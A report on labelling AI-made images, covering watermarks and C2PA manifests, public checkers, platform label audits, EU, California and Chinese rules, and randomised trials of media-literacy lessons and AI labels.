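Fact-checkers and ordinary readers need access to watermark checkers, but an attacker can also submit many pictures to a checker and learn from its answers. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their checkers to everyone. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, which would slow an attacker but could also inconvenience a newsroom with hundreds of pictures to check after a disaster.

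## Measurements of labelling and verification in use

Viewers see a label on an AI-made picture only if the generator marks the picture, the mark survives until posting, and the platform reads the mark and displays a label. Journalists and a standards body have begun to measure how often these steps fail.

### Marking by the generators

OpenAI began attaching C2PA manifests to pictures from its DALL·E 3 generator in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026), the company then added SynthID watermarks to pictures from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. The watermarking seems to have started slightly earlier, since Ali found the watermark in pictures posted from 25 April. According to OpenAI's help page, some pictures still lack one or both marks because coverage varies by product, model, file type and date.

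Meta's generator writes a standard tag for AI-made content into the ordinary photo metadata, without a signed manifest, as IPTC explains. It also adds Content Seal, Meta's own invisible watermark, according to a survey of checking tools by EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters.

Google publishes the largest counts. It had marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID by May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. The total had passed 180 billion by early October, including media from partners such as OpenAI, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The last two figures imply an average of about 570 million newly marked items a day.

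These totals count marks at creation. They don't measure how many watermarks are still readable, or what share of all AI-made pictures ever had one. Nobody can count the unmarked pictures directly, because people can run open-weight models on their own computers.

### What a public checker reports

For more than a year, Google let only selected journalists, researchers and other testers use its SynthID Detector website. It opened the site to everyone in October 2026. Google's announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), appeared on 7 October, but *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) dates the opening to 6 October.

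The site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Previously, people had to know which checker to use, because Gemini recognised only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's site recognised only OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

SynthID Detector gives one of two results. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model with SynthID probably generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means only that the software found no confident signal. The picture may be a genuine photograph, or a fake from a generator that didn't use SynthID when the picture was made. Heavy editing or compression may also have damaged the watermark. If someone changed a word on a protest sign with an ordinary image editor, the detector would correctly find no watermark, even though the picture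 is false.

Positive results also need careful interpretation. OpenAI says its checker looks for signs that its tools "processed" an image, audio file or PDF. An employee who asked ChatGPT to straighten a photograph of a genuine receipt could therefore end up with a marked file. A clerk who sees the mark has good reason to ask for the original, but not yet to accuse anyone.

Checkers miss some marked files. EBU found that SynthID missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated picture. It also cites a Reuters test from July 2026 in which Meta's checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Neither report gives a failure rate, but cropping a picture and photographing a screen are both easy, and a photograph of a screen is an ordinary way to send a document.

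People make about 1 million verification requests a day across all of Google's services, including the Gemini app and the new site, according to *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026). With 570 million items newly marked each day, that is about one check for every 570 items. The ratio is rough, because people also check old pictures and genuine ones, but it suggests that few viewers of a generated picture ever check it.

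Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative told Simons that there was no other way to use the site. The site deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours, which may worry someone who wants to check a medical bill. The site's terms also forbid bulk checks by software, so an insurer could not use it to screen every claim. OpenAI has offered an API for bulk checks since July 2026, but it detects only OpenAI's marks.

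A thorough check would also include the separate tools for Meta's pictures and for those made with TikTok and its sister apps. Even then, a fake from an open-weight model could pass all of them.

### Why uploads lose the record

Social media sites seldom show viewers the exact file that was uploaded. Their software decodes the picture into pixels, makes copies in several sizes for phones and larger screens, compresses each copy and saves it as a new file. The new file includes the original metadata only if the site's engineers have set the software to copy it. Many sites discard metadata on purpose because it takes up space and may reveal where the photographer lives.

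To preserve the picture's history, the platform would have to add its own signed C2PA manifest recording the resizing. If it only copied the existing manifest into the new file, the manifest's hash would no longer match the resized picture.

Showing a label is much easier, because the platform can read the manifest when the file arrives, save the result in its own database and display a label beside the picture, even if it then discards the manifest. In 2025, Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A label stored in a platform's database is also not part of the picture file, so someone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere may be posting a file with no provenance record.

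### Labels on five social platforms

Indicator has twice tested how often platforms label AI-made images and videos. In the first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts containing such content, and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). For the second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an Indicator reporter used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to make more than 200 images and videos in early 2026, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

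The table combines Indicator's percentages with IPTC's account of which marks each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's manifests and Meta's tag, but not Google's manifests |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's tag |
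| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's pictures; it does not seem to read C2PA manifests |

The two platforms that scored 67% probably recognised two of the three companies' marks and missed the third entirely, rather than failing on a random third of pictures. This would give 67% if the reporter used the three companies' tools about equally. It also makes labelling a weaker defence against deliberate fakes, because a forger who finds one combination of generator and platform that produces no label can keep using it.

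Instagram's result is the most surprising, since Meta owns the platform. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta's generator, and all 15 labels were on those, Instagram failed to label 20 of the 35 images made with its parent company's tool.

Most of these failures should be easy to fix. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software could read only the simpler records that OpenAI wrote. IPTC recommends that generators write both a manifest and the ordinary metadata tag, so that a platform that reads either one can add a label. Four of the five platforms, all except Instagram, had already improved since October 2025, when the best of them, Pinterest, labelled 55%.

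The audit tested labelling under favourable conditions, since all the pictures came from companies that mark their output in some way and the reporter was not trying to hide their origin. Indicator did not report separate results for receipts or signs, but the overall results should apply to them too, because a platform that reads metadata doesn't need to examine the picture. The results may be out of date. The reporter posted the pictures before OpenAI adopted SynthID and before the main labelling laws took effect, and Indicator's next audit, in August 2026, covered checking tools instead of platforms.

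### Manifests on news sites

Indicator started with marked pictures and counted the labels, whereas IPTC's Metawatch project collects pictures from websites and checks them for manifests. By its crawl of 1 July 2026, Metawatch had found 15 manifests on 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*.

Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and without those pictures the share falls to about 0.16%. The others were on seven news sites: Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, The Astana Times in Kazakhstan, Mauriactu in Mauritania, Le Pays in Chad, 237actu in Cameroon, Livedoor News in Japan and The Kathmandu Post in Nepal. IPTC names only the sites with manifests, so its results don't show how well the whole sample represents the world's news sites.

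OpenAI had signed six of the manifests, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None came from a camera maker, and IPTC was the only publisher or news body among the signers. The sample contained no examples of the main use that C2PA's supporters describe for journalism, a record that leads from the newspaper back to the camera.

Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its picture. According to IPTC, such a mismatch is usually caused by a content delivery network. These networks keep copies of a site's pictures on servers close to its readers and often compress them again. A validator would report the file as altered, although the site's own delivery system may have made the change.

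The share of sampled pictures with a manifest rose from 0.09% on 19 May to 0.22% on 15 June and then stayed there. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the increase came from only 11 more pictures and the sample seems to have grown in the same period. The 0.22% figure also does not measure how often manifests survive, because most of the pictures probably never had one.

### What the EU, California and China require

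| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, with marking by all providers due by 2 December | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Generators | Machine-readable mark on all output | Hidden mark, optional visible label and a free public checker, if they have over 1 million monthly users | Hidden mark in the metadata, and a visible label on content that could mislead |
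| People who post or publish | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | No general duty to label | Must declare AI-made content |
| Platforms | No duty in Article 50 | From 2027, must read and show standard provenance data | Must check for marks and add labels |

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires suppliers of generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Professional users must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake, which the act defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An AI-made picture of a false notice on a real bank's door would usually meet that definition.

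News reports often describe the duty as broader than it is. Digital Journal's *Made by AI?* (2026) says that deepfakes and other AI-generated content must carry labels, and EBU's summary is similar. A hidden watermark can satisfy the supplier's duty, and the duty of visible disclosure applies only to deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from visible disclosure. A private person who posted a fake placard to mock a stranger would probably not have to label it under Article 50, although the company behind the generator would still have to mark the picture.

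According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, 82 signatories of the relevant section of the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to provide a public tool for detecting their content. Other suppliers only have to make their content detectable in some way.

California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of large generators to hide a record in each picture that gives the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a visible label, but the user decides whether to add it, and someone making a fake receipt will decline. The hidden record and the free checker therefore matter most against fraud. The act covers images, video and audio but not plain text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the state can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation,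 but deceived individuals cannot sue under the act.

From 1 January 2027, large social networks, search engines and mass messaging services must check uploads for standard provenance data and let users see it. They must not knowingly remove that data where keeping it is technically feasible. These duties address the failures that Indicator found in March 2026. Sites that host generators for download must stop knowingly offering any that add no marks. Camera makers must offer signing on new models from 2028.

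China has the strictest rules for platforms. A platform must check uploaded files for a hidden mark and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no mark but the user has declared the content AI-made, the label must say that it may be. If the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-made. The rules also forbid people to remove or forge the marks maliciously. However, a company may supply a picture without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility, so a fraud victim may get no warning. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months, which could help the police after a fraud.

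None of these laws requires a label when someone changes a sign by hand in an ordinary image editor. The EU's marking duty covers open-weight models but is hard to enforce for them, because a person who runs one at home can switch off the step that adds the mark. California's rule for hosting sites may make unmarked generators harder to find, but it cannot affect copies that people already have.

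### Compliance in the first weeks

Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested compliance with the checker requirement in August 2026. They chose 13 companies that seemed to exceed California's threshold of a million users, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the music generator Suno. Seven had no dedicated public checker, apparently in breach of the law. Only one of the other six had a checker that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

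Indicator ran its tests in the first days after the deadline, so some of the missing checkers may have appeared since. The errors of the existing checkers are more worrying, because each company knows exactly what mark it adds and only has to detect it. Indicator ran 243 tests in all, but the number of companies with a flawless checker doesn't show whether the others missed one image or most of them.

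The evidence on platforms is older and covers voluntary promises. Indicator's two audits tested services that operate outside China, so they don't show whether Chinese platforms follow China's stricter rules. Repeating the March audit in 2027 would show whether California's new duty has changed what viewers see there.

### How many fake signs a label would reveal

No study has measured what share of fake signs carry a label when viewers see them on social media. The figures above allow a rough estimate:

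share of fakes with a label = share marked when made × share still marked when posted × share of those that the platform labels

The *first* number depends on which tools forgers use. SynthID helped confirm four of the five October fakes described earlier, which suggests 80% as a high value. But fact-checkers find marked pictures easier to confirm, and many fake signs come from ordinary image editors or open-weight models, so the middle estimate assumes 60% and the low one 40%.

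The second number is a guess. A screenshot removes the metadata that the platforms in Indicator's audit seem to have relied on, and an earlier upload to another site may remove it too. The three estimates assume that 25%, 50% or 90% of the marked fakes still have their metadata when someone posts them. For the last number, Indicator's audit gives a low value of 14% for Instagram, a high value of 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest, and a simple average of 46% for the five platforms.

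| Estimate | Marked when made | Still marked when posted | Labelled by the platform | Fakes with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 25% | 14% | 1% |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 46% | 14% |
| High | 80% | 90% | 67% | 48% |

Under the middle assumptions, labels would identify about one in seven fake signs. The range is wide mainly because nobody has measured the first two numbers. Even under the high estimate, about half the fakes would be unlabelled, and a forger could avoid most metadata-based labels by posting a screenshot of the image.

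If platforms labelled every marked picture that reached them, the middle estimate would rise only from 14% to 30%. To go much higher, they would also have to read watermarks, which often survive a screenshot. If 60% of fakes had a watermark and 90% of those watermarks remained readable, automatic checks could identify 54% of fakes. A determined viewer could identify the same share today by trying each company's checker, but few people seem to do this, judging by the number of daily checks.

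Labels on social media do not help an office that receives a fake receipt by email, because the file does not pass through a platform that could label it. The office has to check the file itself. A forged receipt that comes straight from ChatGPT may still have its manifest and watermark, and a program that sends every uploaded receipt to OpenAI's API could find them before anyone approves the claim. If the employee instead submits a photograph of the receipt on a laptop screen, the file will have lost the manifest and may have lost the watermark too.

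## Trials of media education and of labels

Labels probably identify only a minority of the fake signs on social media, so viewers often have to judge a picture for themselves. Media education aims to improve their judgement. Researchers have tested both lessons and labels in randomised trials.

### Four kinds of lesson

Lists of visual flaws describe the mistakes that image generators make, such as merged fingers, shadows that point the wrong way and garbled lettering. They should work by directing attention, because few people inspect a picture systematically unless told to. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, cite an earlier experiment in which only 2% of participants used a strategy such as careful zooming without being prompted.

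In *practice with feedback*, the learner judges a series of pictures and finds out after each one whether the answer was right, without being taught any rules. With enough examples, people should pick up differences they may not be able to put into words.

*Advance warning*, which psychologists call inoculation or prebunking, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works. In the online game Bad News, for example, players pretend to spread misinformation. A lesson about fake signs could show how someone ridicules a protester by rewriting a placard. People who know the trick might then be wary of an embarrassing placard even if the picture has no visible flaw.

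*Lateral reading* means leaving the page to find out who published a picture and whether anyone else has reported the event, instead of studying the picture. Lead Stories exposed the fake *Charlie Hebdo* cover this way. The method works however realistic the fake is, but it takes time and needs an outside record to check against.

### Discernment and suspicion

A lesson can raise people's hit rate by making them better judges, or just by making them call more pictures fake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these two effects. It measures discernment with a number called d' ("d-prime"):

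d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Someone who guesses has a hit rate equal to their false alarm rate, so their d' is 0. Someone who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly rejects 16% of genuine pictures has a d' of about 2.

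Suppose that a lesson raises the hit rate from 60% to 75%, which looks like a success, but the false alarm rate also rises from 30% to 45%:

before: 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78

after: 0.674 − (−0.126) ≈ 0.80

Discernment has hardly changed. People have become more suspicious, not better at telling fakes from genuine pictures. A second number, the criterion, shows the change in suspicion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

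A lower value means that people are readier to say "fake". In this example it falls from 0.14 to −0.27.

Plain accuracy can hide the problem. If half the pictures in the test are fake, these people score 65% both before and after the lesson. If two thirds are fake, their score rises from 63% to 68%, because calling more pictures fake raises the score when most of the pictures are fake.

### Lessons tested on AI-made pictures

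Geissler and colleagues used exactly that mixture, with ten fakes and five real photographs, but reported the results for each kind separately. They recruited 1,200 US adults online and randomly assigned them to one of five short lessons or to none. The fakes came from generators such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3, and half of them had gone viral.

The first group read five written hints about typical flaws. The second got the same hints with an example picture for each, and the third played a game based on the same material, in which they had 30 seconds to click on the error. The fourth practised on ten pictures with feedback, and the fifth read a paragraph about how image generators work. The team later repeated the whole experiment with 600 new participants.

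The table shows the results immediately after the lessons, with d' calculated from each group's average rates.

| Lesson | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Hit rate, repeat | False alarm rate, repeat | d', repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 68.5% | 16.7% | 1.45 |
| Written hints | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 79.8% | 22.3% | 1.59 |
| Hints with example pictures | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 81.1% | 16.9% | 1.84 |
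| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 77.7% | 25.2% | 1.43 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 69.2% | 15.0% | 1.54 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 71.8% | 19.8% | 1.43 |

Hints with example pictures worked best in both experiments. In the first, some of the 13-point gain probably came from people becoming more suspicious. If the untaught group had said "fake" often enough to match the taught group's 74.3% detection rate, its false alarm rate would have risen to about 26%. The taught group's rate was only 20.0%, so its members had also become better at telling fake pictures from real ones. In the repeat, the taught group caught many more fakes than the untaught group, with almost no extra false alarms.

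The game's result in the repeat closely resembles the invented example. Players caught 9 percentage points more fakes than the untaught group but also called 8.5 points more real photographs fake, so their d' was slightly lower. The game would have seemed successful if only the hit rate had been reported.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but the statistical test was inconclusive. In the first experiment, the results for the hints with pictures were compatible with anything from about one percentage point fewer false alarms to nine points more.

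The benefits also faded. Two weeks later, none of the taught groups in the first experiment was reliably better at catching fakes than the untaught group. In the repeat, people who had seen the example pictures still caught 77.5% of fakes, compared with 68.9% for the untaught group. Effects on sharing were even less stable. In the first experiment, the untaught group was willing to share 14.7% of the fakes it had recognised, compared with 6.3% for the group that saw example pictures, but the repeat did not find this difference.

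The participants were paid volunteers, and about 86% of those in the first analysis had studied beyond high school. They also knew that some pictures would be fake, while people scrolling through a feed get no such warning. The people who most need a lesson may also never see one.

Discernment also improved after a longer lesson. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), an expert spent 30 minutes showing 32 US intelligence analysts 50 AI-made pictures and seven real ones, pointing out flaws in bodies, textures, objects, lighting and cultural details. The analysts judged one set of 40 pictures before the lesson and a different set of 40 afterwards, with two groups seeing the sets in opposite orders.

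The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real pictures. These figures seem to be mistaken, because they come from a term in the statistical model that reflects how much easier one set of pictures was than the other, not the effect of the training. Comparing the same pictures before and after the lesson, using the model's other published values, shows that accuracy rose by about 6 points on set A and 5 on set B. The hit rate rose from about 78% to 86%, and the false alarm rate fell from about 36% to 33%.

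That is still a good result, since both rates improved. Kamali and colleagues also calculated d' in a way that cancels out the difference between the sets, and it rose by 0.36. But the analysts improved mainly at catching fakes, whereas the paper presents better recognition of real pictures as its main finding. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone received the training. Nobody tested the analysts again later.

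Lessons about AI-made faces have often made people worse at recognising real ones. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, a short lesson left the trained group 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the untrained one. The gain came from fake faces, while performance on real faces declined. Kamali and colleagues cite another trial, by Chen and colleagues, in which training improved accuracy by nearly 20 points on fake faces and reduced it by 5 on real ones. They describe a similar decline in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which trained both people with exceptional face recognition skills and ordinary viewers.

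Chen and colleagues suspected that their participants became more suspicious because the training included no real faces. The analysts' lesson did include real pictures, chosen to show that compression and poor focus can also cause odd details. Tan and colleagues found that people already reject about half of genuine receipts, so a lesson about fake receipts should include plenty of real ones that are creased, faded or badly printed.

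These trials included no such lesson. They used images of faces, people and general scenes, and none measured how well participants judge signs, receipts or documents. The gains may not carry over, since a page has no hands or skin to inspect.

### The dispute over advance warnings

Researchers have tested advance warnings on far more people, but mostly with news headlines and posts rather than AI-made pictures. They disagree about whether the warnings help people tell true content from false.

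Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. In contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, an analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reports that media literacy training and inoculation did not improve discernment, and that people became more likely to call any item false.

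Both teams separated discernment from suspicion, but their results may differ because they pooled different lessons. Simchon and colleagues concentrated on games and videos, while the other analysis also covered media literacy training and an exercise in which people wrote letters to their elders. An average across such varied lessons may not show how well the best of them work.

The main dispute is over the Bad News game. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, an earlier re-analysis found that in all but two cases the game made players more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true from false. The paper's own experiment, with Indian headlines, also found no evidence of better discernment. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the earlier re-analysis included only eight studies, and treats a later one, which included 33, as a direct rebuttal.

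An earlier, widely cited meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation does not settle the matter. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) corresponded with one of its authors and then reported "serious concerns" about it in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

Even if the warnings improve discernment in a test, people may not apply them elsewhere. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, examined lessons about emotional manipulation. They note that such lessons clearly help people recognise a technique when a researcher asks about it, but, as their title indicates, the effect in a feed was limited.

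In the critical meta-analysis, paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them more suspicious. This suggests that people often can judge an item but do not make the effort. An employer might therefore gain more by giving staff time to check expense claims, and a reason to do it well, than by only sending them to a class.

### How advice goes out of date

A list of flaws is useful only as long as generators make those mistakes. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, published *Fact check* (2023), a guide to spotting AI-made images, when image generators still garbled most writing. On 18 August 2026, DW published a revised version, *Fact check* (2026). It says that the days of four-fingered politicians are gone, but it still lists "gibberish-filled text" among common AI errors. Its example is an older picture about a 2025 knife attack in Hamburg, in which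 the text was gibberish.

Other guides have given the same advice. Euronews (2025) told readers in February 2025 to look for scrambled lettering on signs, billboards and product labels, about a month before OpenAI built its much better image generator into GPT-4o. The hints that Geissler and colleagues taught also mention incomprehensible text and logos. In October 2026, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) described garbled text as one of the defects that people were still commonly told to look for.

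The advice to look for garbled text still helps with some fakes, such as the Pink Panther pictures of October 2026, but people may wrongly trust a sign because its text is clean. Suppose there are 100 fake signs and 100 real ones, all the real ones correctly spelled. If the generator garbles 80 of the fakes, 20 of the 120 correctly spelled signs are fake, or 17%. If it garbles only five, 95 of the 195 are fake, or 49%. Correct spelling was once a fairly good reason to trust a sign, but it is now almost useless for distinguishing real signs from fakes.

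Experienced people also mistake the absence of a familiar flaw for proof that an image is real. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for investigative journalists, describes a fact-checker who declared an AI-made image authentic because a hand had five fingers. It mentions earlier protest signs that read "STTPO THE MADNESSS" and warns that checking the spelling "now rarely works". The guide then lists other flaws, including skin that looks too perfect and perspective lines that do not meet. These clues may stay useful longer than spelling errors, but they will probably go out of date too.

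Advice to check sources and context applies whichever generator made a picture. DW's guide discusses an altered broadcast picture showing an Adolf Hitler lookalike at a 2026 World Cup match. A real lookalike would have attracted attention, but no reputable news organisation reported one and no fan posted a photograph from another angle. The guide also recommends a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture and can reveal the original behind an edited sign. If these checks are inconclusive, DW advises against sharing the picture.

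A reverse image search can also find a provenance mark. In Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google's search showed that a picture of a supposed event in Birmingham carried Google's watermark. Euronews (2026) also points readers to the Database of Known Fakes, a collection of published fact checks.

These methods also have limits. A search for a picture made an hour ago may return nothing, and a forged receipt sent to one employer will almost never appear in a database. For private documents, the equivalent of lateral reading is to call the issuer or check the payment records. No trial described here taught office staff to do this and measured how many forgeries they caught and how many honest people they inconvenienced.

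The evidence for teaching the public to check sources is mixed. Kamali and colleagues describe a trial by Guess and colleagues in which Facebook's general tips for spotting false news improved discernment in the United States by 26.5%. The effect did not last, and the tips failed among people who seldom used social media. Kamali and colleagues also cite a study by Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. One possible reason is that searching for a false claim's wording leads to other pages that repeat it. Telling people to "look it up" may therefore be too vague, and a useful lesson would also have to teach them which results to trust.

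### What people think an AI label means

A label could save people from having to judge whether AI made a picture. They still have to judge whether the claim made with the picture is true, and experiments suggest that many people mistakenly think the label settles this too.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images. Everyone said whether they believed each claim.

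The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Image | Claim | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | People believed it less |
| AI-made | True | People believed it less |
| Human-made | False | People believed it more |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

The labels' intended effect was small. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. If one in seven of these fakes had a label, the gain of 2.8 percentage points would average 0.4 points across all of them.

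Labels also made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones (d' was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without). People seem to have taken "AI-generated" to mean "false" and the absence of a label as a sign that the claim was true. They still did this when some labels were wrong.

This could be a serious problem with fake signs. Hand-edited photographs, such as the one with the "Rapists Welcome" placards, would correctly get no AI label, and they might look more trustworthy than before in a feed full of labels.

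A larger study supports these findings. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but people also believed the labelled posts less and were less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some images had labels, the unlabelled ones seemed more authentic.

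*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how a picture was made with labels that warn that it may mislead. According to the review *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on people's intention to share or react, and warnings about harm worked better. But a platform can attach an AI label automatically after reading a watermark, while a warning requires somebody to judge the claim.

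More detailed labels alone do not seem to change behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people found longer labels more transparent but engaged with the images as much as before. LeeYouk's system blurs the AI-made parts of a picture and lets the viewer reveal them. For a protest photograph, this could show at once that someone had changed the placard but not the crowd. The study of this system had only 15 viewers and depended on creators willing to disclose their edits, which a forger would not do.

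Results for written text differ from those for images. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults considered an article less accurate when it had an AI label. Yet in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), the label did not significantly change how persuasive AI-written arguments about public policy were to 1,601 Americans. People can apparently trust a text less and still be persuaded by its argument. We can probably infer little from these results about fake bank notices, which contain no argument.

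Signed provenance may cause the same confusion. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment with indicators similar to Content Credentials, in which participants confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the picture. A viewer who makes this mistake could take a trusted camera signature as proof that the text on a photographed sign is true.

### Evidence on the liar's dividend

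The more people hear about realistic fakes, the easier it may become to dismiss genuine evidence. The most direct evidence of this comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), in which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. These denials increased support for the politician when the report was written, but were largely ineffective against video. The experiments did not test pictures of documents, but a leaked letter might be as easy to deny as a written report, because the viewer does not see the politician speaking.

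Other studies show that people already doubt genuine information more than they should. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People could tell true news from false, but they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment showed the same tendency, with or without labels. This doubt makes it easier for a liar to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, but the studies do not show that new fakes caused it.

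Checking tools can add to doubts about real photographs. DW reports that X's chatbot Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza as one taken in Iraq in 2014. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the photograph could cite that answer.

Lessons and labels could make such denials more effective. If a lesson raises the false alarm rate from 17% to 25%, as the game did in Geissler and colleagues' repeat, about one more person in 12 will doubt a given real photograph. Labels may lead people to believe unlabelled fakes, but a false AI label on genuine evidence would help anyone who denied it. None of the trials of lessons or labels described here included a public figure who denied genuine evidence, so they did not measure the size of this effect.

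### The case for continuing with both

Supporters of education reply that only some lessons cause suspicion and that better ones can avoid it. Simchon and colleagues' results support this for news, and the repeat experiment's results for hints with example pictures support it for AI-made images. Geissler and colleagues add that short lessons cost little and work on any platform, including those without labels. Teachers can replace the examples when generators improve, and could repeat the lesson before its effect fades.

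This reply is convincing about cost but less so about keeping lessons up to date. The DW guide shows that a fact-checking team can leave an old clue in place even when it revises its advice. Schools and employers update their material less often. A lesson about checking sources would need fewer revisions, although the trials offer less evidence that it works.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues defend labels despite their own results. They argue that even a small benefit could be worthwhile because no single measure stops misinformation. Of the participants who had seen labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms. Labels also tell viewers that AI made a picture, which they may want to know even when the claim is true. The side effects were small, which weakens the case for abandoning labels.

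They recommend that platforms explain what a label means and also certify authentic material. YouTube, for instance, can show "Captured with a camera" when C2PA data supports it. An explanation might stop people from reading "AI-generated" as "false", but it may do less to reduce misplaced trust in unlabelled pictures. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier study of fact-check warnings in which unlabelled items gained credibility even after participants had learned how the labelling worked. A trial could test this by teaching half the participants what AI labels mean, then showing everyone the same mixture of labelled fakes, unlabelled fakes and genuine signs.
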